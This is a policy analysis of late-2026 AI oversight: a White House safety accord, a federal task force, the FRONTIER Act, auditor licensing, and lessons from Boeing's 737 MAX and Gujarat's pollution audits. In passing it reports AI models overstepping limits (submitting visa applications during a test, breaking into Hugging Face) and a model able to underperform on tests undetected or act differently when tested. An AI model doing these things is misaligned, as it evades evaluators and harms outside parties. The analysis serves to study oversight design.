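The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips the others use. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign.

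Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The dates in the table come from a White House statement of 3 December.

| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking | Which abilities are too dangerous and how well the controls must work | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
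| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and someone fixes any problems | Whether the team can stop a release | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who qualifies, what they may see and whether the public sees the result | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the others and ensure that problems get fixed | What makes the committee independent | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

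The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company wants a filter to block 90% of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor can give the company a clean report even though one in ten gets through. An auditor working to this standard would catch a company that broke its own rules, but not one whose rules were too weak.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when an auditor helped design the controls under review. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her complaint is a good one, even though she runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment, and so has a commercial interest in strict standards for it.

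The December timetable makes that more likely, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need minimum standards for the auditor to check them against. Hiring early is sensible, since an audit takes time to plan, but an auditor with nothing yet to audit could easily end up advising on the standards. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports that no date has been set for finishing the audits.

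The board committee is potentially the strongest of the four layers because a board can overrule a chief executive. But its strength depends on who controls the shareholder votes. Zuckerberg controls most of them at Meta, so directors who blocked a release against his wishes could soon lose their seats.

Some signatories were already doing part of this. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, provided for internal and board review. The accord could make more difference at xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index.

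### The promised overseer and committee

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he was only considering a ten-person board.

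Trump named an overseer five days later. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The White House does not seem to have appointed the committee of ten, and the task force is a poor substitute if the committee was meant to bring in outsiders. None of the task force's four leaders is an AI researcher. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, and Kupor came from a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

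The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord, while Michael would build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

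The task force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, and Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, says this prompted the task force's first action. But the leaders didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored them. House Speaker Mike Johnson had similarly spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short of the accord, and Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, thought his remark raised questions about enforcement.

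Existing law might impose a few consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could probably pursue a developer that advertised an independent audit but never had one. It would have much more trouble pursuing a developer that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord doesn't define a proper audit.

### The case for self-regulation

The best argument for self-regulation is that the companies have the knowledge and the evidence. They employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and they can see a model months before anyone else. Even METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for the transcripts they read. A government inspector would also have to start by asking the developer's staff what to look at.

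However, a company can have the evidence and still fail to understand it or act on it, as when OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Governments can also gain expertise by hiring, as the British institute has done, and obtain evidence by demanding documents, as the European Commission has the power to do.

Supporters also argue that rules become outdated too quickly, as California's computing threshold will. Companies can change an internal rule in a week, and under the accord they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

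This is a strong argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring developers by law to show inspectors their test results, which would make as much sense in ten years as it does now. Companies can also use flexibility to loosen their rules, as several did with their promises to pause.

The third argument is that developers have reputations to protect. Trump told reporters that "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A disaster could scare off a developer's investors and business customers in a day. That threat probably works well against failures customers notice, such as a chatbot that leaks their files.

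Self-regulation works badly for the failures that people fear most. Customers can't punish a company for a weak safeguard they don't know about, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused a disaster costing $5 trillion, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the damage. A bad reputation also seems to have done the industry little harm so far. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, yet about half of Americans use chatbots.

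Competition makes all of this worse, even among companies that want to be careful. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend another two months on testing. The extra tests would save a developer $100 million in expected accident costs, but a developer that delays alone loses $300 million in sales to its rival. If both delay, neither loses sales and each is $100 million better off than if both release now. But whatever its rival does, each developer is $200 million better off releasing now, so neither delays.

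A law requiring the tests would leave both companies better off. A voluntary agreement could too, if each company could see that the others were complying, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish an audit.

Self-regulation also tends to work better when the alternative is worse for the industry. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but on the same day Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that his administration could be harsh, but it did not give companies a rule they could avoid by behaving well. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with the president. That doesn't prove Brockman got anything in return, but Trump is hardly independent of the people he oversees if they fund a committee aligned with him.

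### A standards body and tests by rivals

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht.

FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees help fund it. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and supervises its work. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

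An AI standards body modeled on FINRA could pay industry salaries and change its tests without waiting for Congress. But FINRA's power comes from the law that requires brokers to join and from the SEC, which oversees it. Without similar backing, an AI body's members could leave when a test went badly. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, even though his brokerage was a member. Its explanation was that the fraud took place in the firm's investment-advice business, outside FINRA's jurisdiction. A body that tested AI models only before deployment would have a similar gap, since the worst incidents of the summer happened inside developers' own test systems.

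Musk suggested that companies test each other's models before release. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and also wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals have the expertise that government testers often lack, and they have a motive to find faults. But they might also exaggerate those faults, or learn trade secrets from an unreleased model. Two companies that test each other repeatedly could also tacitly agree not to embarrass each other.

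The American nuclear industry has made a similar kind of self-regulation work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the institute succeeded partly because one more accident anywhere could have ruined every operator. AI companies may be in the same position. But nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by helping each other, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. The institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and no US regulator has comparable power over AI models.

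### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before exceeding one. The two wrote that they would prefer never to build superintelligence if it meant losing human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The proposal goes well beyond the accord, which doesn't limit what anyone may build.

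Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity is objective and easy to compute, and it tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power. These properties make it attractive for an agreement between companies that don't trust each other.

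Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of text.

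A developer could easily game the measure by adding a final step that flattens the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 90%, so its perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the added step lowers that probability to 60%, the perplexity rises to about 1.7. The right token would still be the model's first choice, so a user who always took the first choice would get the same answers from a model that now looked less capable.

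Perplexity is also an odd way to compare a model with a person. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models, which were far below human ability at most other things. Perplexity scores can therefore rank models against each other, but not measure how far they exceed human ability in general.

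Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so the reply was mostly a criticism of the measure. Tests of practical skill would be more relevant, but companies could game those too, particularly now that OpenAI's Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Whichever measure companies choose, an outsider would need to run it on the full model, using material the developer hasn't seen.

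### How Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments had proved limited "from the financial industry to aviation". Aviation is also a useful test of self-regulation, because the American regulator let a manufacturer do much of its own checking and investigators later examined the results in detail.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it selected and managed these employees. An FAA office with roughly 45 staff supervised about 1,500 of them. The FAA first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016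 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general (2020).

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had launched a more fuel-efficient rival. Boeing put larger engines on an old design, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, and added software called MCAS to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

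The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have led to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed with the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In an early simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

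Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. In 2016, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA, and 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

The FAA also performed poorly. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

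In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA but changed the terms. The FAA must now approve each of these employees and give them an adviser at the agency whom they can contact directly. Companies may not interfere with their work and must disclose information about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical systems that depend on those assumptions. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against employees in the unit, for example through their salaries.

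### Where the comparison with AI holds

Boeing's employees were in a similar position to those at AI companies. They knew the product better than any official did, and their employer wanted to release it before a rival took its customers. The information that might have prevented the crashes was scattered among people who didn't see its importance, much as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. The risk to Boeing's reputation didn't prevent the mistake, although few companies had more to lose from a crash and the grounding cost it more than $20 billion.

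But delegation had a respectable record before the 737 MAX. In the more than nine years before the Lion Air crash, accidents on scheduled American passenger airlines killed one passenger, and manufacturers were checking much of their own work during that time. This record supports self-checking under a strong regulator with established standards more than it supports self-regulation. Aviation rules require a failure that would destroy an aircraft to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. No developer can calculate a comparable number for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon, and a model, unlike a wing, can behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

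Crashes also reveal mistakes. Investigators had the wreckage and flight recorders, and the second accident made the pattern obvious within five months. A flaw in an AI safeguard could go unnoticed for years, or be discovered only after a disaster much larger than a plane crash. But a closed AI model is easier to withdraw than an aircraft. Its developer can do so in an evening, as Anthropic did in June, while airlines own their aircraft and lose money every day the planes are grounded.

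The accord gives the government much less control over AI developers than the FAA had over Boeing. Boeing's employees were exercising a power that belonged to the FAA, and the agency could withdraw it. In November 2019 it withdrew part of that power by having its own inspectors, instead of Boeing, issue the safety certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft. Under the accord, a developer's internal team and auditor exercise no government power, so the task force has none to withdraw if they do the work badly.

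## The FRONTIER Act and licensed private auditors

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire private auditors whose licences the government could withdraw. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Auditors would have a larger role than under the White House accord, because they would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. But each developer would still choose and pay its own auditor, and an experiment with factories in India suggests this is a serious weakness.

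### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. It divides developers into three classes, based partly on what a company earned and spent over the past three years. Larger developers have all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional duties.

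| Class | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company over the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it did |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

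A developer would normally have 72 hours to report a serious incident. Losing control of a model would count as a serious incident even if the model did no damage. Including such cases would avoid the gap in EU incident reporting that the German wiki case exposed.

The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. It would probably override Illinois's compulsory audits, but not California's child-safety audits of chatbots, because states could still protect minors. In early September the bill was still in the House committees that received it in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

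### Following a framework and having a good one

In the yearly compliance audit, auditors check whether a developer did what it promised in its framework. If it promised to spend a week testing whether a model would help with biological weapons, it passes if it tested for a week. The adequacy assessment, which only very large developers need, addresses the harder and more useful question of whether a week is enough.

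The bill's definition of "adequate" is surprisingly lenient, though. It requires only that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the expected benefit is *B* and a disaster would cost *D* with probability *p*, a literal reading of the test is

*B* > *p* × *D*.

A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass with almost a 20% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The test also doesn't require cheap safeguards. Suppose the chance of that disaster is 5%, and a $10 million safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would prevent $25 billion of expected damage, but the model passes without it because the $200 billion in expected benefits is more than the $50 billion in expected damage. The government could write stricter minimum requirements into its regulations, but a better definition would depend on whether any further safeguard is worth its cost.

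The verification organisation must report at least every six months, and it sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. That makes it harder for the developer to get the wording softened before the government sees it, although the bill does not forbid showing the developer a draft. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the verification organisation has another seven to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

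The bill doesn't plainly require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a report or breaking the framework, but none for having safeguards that the auditor finds inadequate. The regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase might refer only to failings by the auditors, or it might fill this gap. Congress should settle this in the bill, because otherwise a developer could publish a report that harshly criticizes its safeguards without fixing them.

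### Licences and conflicts of interest

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organisations. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

An organisation would lose its licence if it misled the government, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The same would happen if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception would give auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones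 harder to find.

The bill has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments, although the audits are simpler. In a compliance audit, the auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. For adequacy assessments, the bill leaves most of the detail to regulations, which must require assessing organisations to disclose their funding and review their staff's ties to the industry. A lead assessor must also certify that the organisation has no conflicts of interest.

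### Emergency orders

If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would have to explain the decision in writing and consult the Under Secretary, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

A provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, could come first and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, and could demand a hearing where the government would have to show its evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

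If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June 2026, Congress would have received any emergency order against Anthropic, with the reasons for it, within three days. In fact, members were still asking for the evidence after six days. The bill also makes emergency orders the only legal way to suspend a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not have used export controls to do it.

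The secretary could still have kept the models offline for the same 18 days. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds, and the secretary would not have to publish the provisional order. An administration could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a suspension, such as espionage.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, published in early June 2026, proposes a national framework based on state laws, a stronger federal testing centre and a plan to make the country more resilient to AI risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* calls the national framework "reverse federalism", because Congress would copy laws from California, New York and Illinois.

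The testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a model, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, and large developers would also commission yearly compliance audits. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted this civilian centre to do the evaluations, while the White House had just given the job to the National Security Agency. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the plan understated the problem but was much better than expected.

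OpenAI's plan is stricter than the FRONTIER Act about timing. The bill does not require an outside assessment before a release, so a developer could launch a model just after one six-monthly report and wait months for the next, unless the Under Secretary ordered an extra one. The bill is stricter about everything else, because outsiders would judge whether safeguards are adequate and the secretary could suspend a model. Government testers, however, don't depend on developers for business. Congress could easily combine the two plans by having the centre test each model before release while a licensed auditor examines the company.

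### The case for private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private organisations should do most of the auditing and governments should supervise them. They say that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that AI changes too fast for most agencies. But they warn that private auditing without public oversight could turn into "compliance theater", with auditors ticking boxes to satisfy their clients. They therefore want governments to set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing. They also argue that spreading the work among several organisations would keep any one institution from having too much power over AI. The suspension of Anthropic's models lends some support to that last argument.

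The argument about hiring is weaker, because private evaluators don't have many experts either. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. It puts METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, while the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. But private organisations can pay more and hire faster, so they could grow quickly if a law created demand for their work. Several of the paper's authors come from organisations that might benefit from such a law, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, which sponsored California's auditing bill.

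The paper calls for audits of whole companies, because an accurate audit of one well-behaved product can still be misleading. For example, an auditor who saw only OpenAI's public products would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act does well here because its adequacy assessments cover models that developers use only internally.

### Four levels of assurance

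An audit based on three weeks of testing can't justify the same confidence as one based on years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much to rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Time and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Anything the company hides |
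| 2: moderate | Some of the model's inner workings, training logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff | Months; $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | All models, their training data and internal messages about safety | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring systems, or collusion |
| 4: very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of facilities | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

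At level 1, an auditor might say that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That statement depends heavily on what the company chose to show. At level 3, the auditor could say that the company had not carried out any large training run in secret, which would be useful to know even for someone who doesn't much trust the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 if investment began soon. They acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

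The FRONTIER Act would entitle verification organisations to access unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information they reasonably need. That access would be enough for level 2 and perhaps for much of level 3. But for level 3 the paper also requires that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor, so an audit that the developer pays for would not get beyond level 2.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

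The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

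In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

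The old system was corrupt. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants the researchers had assigned them than at plants that had hired them. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

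Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual variation between readings. The drop in water pollution was clear, but the drop in air pollution could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

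The pattern makes sense because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The changes also support one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor would still gain business from a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors. In January 2015 the board adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study.

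### How much of Gujarat's system is in the bill

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | At random | The developer chooses |
| Paying the auditor | From a central fund | The developer pays; there is no central fund |
| Size of the fee | Flat, and high enough to do the work properly | Open to negotiation |
| Rechecks | A random 20%, without warning | When the Under Secretary orders one |
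| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | None, but an auditor can lose its licence for missing a serious problem |

The bill resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The old system also certified auditors, required them to have qualifications and could take away their certificates. AI auditors would work under far more public attention than auditors measuring smoke at textile plants, which might keep them more honest. But public attention did not stop auditors from missing or overlooking enormous frauds at two large companies, Enron and Wirecard.

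Rechecks would be the easiest feature to strengthen. The Under Secretary can already order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, but isn't required to order any or to use a different auditor. Rechecking 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, would not be enough, because AI auditors would write so few. If five developers counted as very large, they would produce about ten regular reports a year. An auditor with one client would write two of them, and would have only a 36% chance of at least one recheck that year (1 − 0.8²). Rechecking half of all reports would raise the chance to 75% and require only five extra assessments a year.

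A judgement is harder to recheck than a measurement. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare results, but two competent auditors could disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by the economist David Rahman, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the Under Secretary could instruct a developer to secretly weaken a filter in a test copy of its model. An auditor that missed several such flaws would have trouble showing that its other findings could be trusted.

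### Auditor shopping and a clearinghouse

A developer that disliked a harsh report could hire a different verification organisation for the next one. The bill doesn't forbid this or require the developer to explain it, although the Under Secretary would notice the change. Even with a ban on paying for a favourable result, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the next contract can still depend on the last report.

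Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues note that this rule would be hard to apply to frontier AI. If the market had five equally large developers, an organisation that worked for all of them and no one else would get 20% of its income from each, above either threshold. It could take on other work, such as testing for smaller companies, but consulting for the same developers would make the problem worse.

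The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would assign evaluators to developers and fund their work. The clearinghouse would add the two most important features of the Gujarat system that the bill lacks. Two level 2 audits a year for each of five developers would cost about $10 million, roughly what Congress gives the federal testing centre. Developers that have each spent at least $10 billion on AI could easily pay that through a compulsory fee. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so Congress would only have to extend it to cover audits.

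A clearinghouse could choose auditors at random from the organisations qualified for each job, after excluding those with conflicts of interest. The choice would have to be limited to qualified organisations because a cybersecurity specialist may know nothing about biological viruses. Developers would reasonably want security checks on auditors they hadn't chosen, but should not be able to reject one just for being strict. The clearinghouse could also become too friendly with the industry, though no auditor would lose work by annoying a particular developer.

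### Too few auditors

A few hundred specialists are not many for a new profession, especially since some work for governments and others have recent ties to developers. But few companies would need the most demanding audits. If five very large developers each needed 15 specialists, they would need 75 in total. Brundage and colleagues think the existing field, with help from academics and larger firms, could probably provide broad coverage at lower levels of assurance. The bill allows organisations to subcontract parts of an assessment, so a large audit firm could handle the records while specialists test the models.

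The timetable is less sensible. Very large developers would have to hire a verification organisation within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one with capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary licensed none, the duty would never begin. If only one qualified, it could have every developer as a client and face no competition. Congress could prevent the first problem by setting a date after which government testers would do the assessments until private testers were ready.

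### No agreed standard

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet written widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. This matters a great deal for adequacy assessments, but less for compliance audits, where the developer's own framework is the standard. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements, and each verification organisation would propose its own tests and methods. A developer could then choose the organisation whose tests its models were most likely to pass.

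Making every auditor use the same tests would stop that, but developers would soon learn to train their models to pass them. The paper recommends fixed goals with methods that can change. As a practical compromise, every auditor could run the same small set of secret tests and also have time to look for weaknesses in its own way. The results of the shared tests would show whether one auditor was consistently more lenient than the others.

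### Whether the rules favour large developers

Expensive rules can protect established companies by keeping out smaller ones. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He is largely right. A yearly level 1 audit at $600,000 would cost a large developer $1.8 million over three years, less than 0.2% of the $1 billion or more it had spent on AI in that time. Two level 2 audits a year at $1 million each would cost a very large developer at most about 0.12% of its revenue.

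The thresholds are more likely to miss a dangerous company than to burden a harmless one. The rules cover a developer only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion on an extremely capable model but sold nothing would need neither a framework nor an audit. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a company that does not prioritise releasing products. Covering any company that exceeds the spending threshold, whatever its revenue, would fix this without affecting start-ups. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if more efficient training made a lower computing threshold necessary.

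### Who checks the licensing body

The Under Secretary would decide whether auditors are independent, but would be in a weak position to do so, because the commerce secretary would make the appointment and the post would have no fixed term or legal protection from dismissal. A secretary who wanted to help a favoured company could press the Under Secretary to revoke its critics' licences or to license a friendly organisation. Such officials can go quickly, as when the department's testing centre lost two directors in three months. The bill also authorises no money for licensing, so the work could fall to people who already have too much to do.

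The bill provides some checks. Expert panels could advise on licences, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many verification organisations exist and how independent they are. But people harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because a small auditor could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster. Brundage and colleagues also favour protecting auditors who work in good faith, but warn against leaving nobody liable. The bill protects auditors too much, since even a grossly negligent one might risk only its licence.

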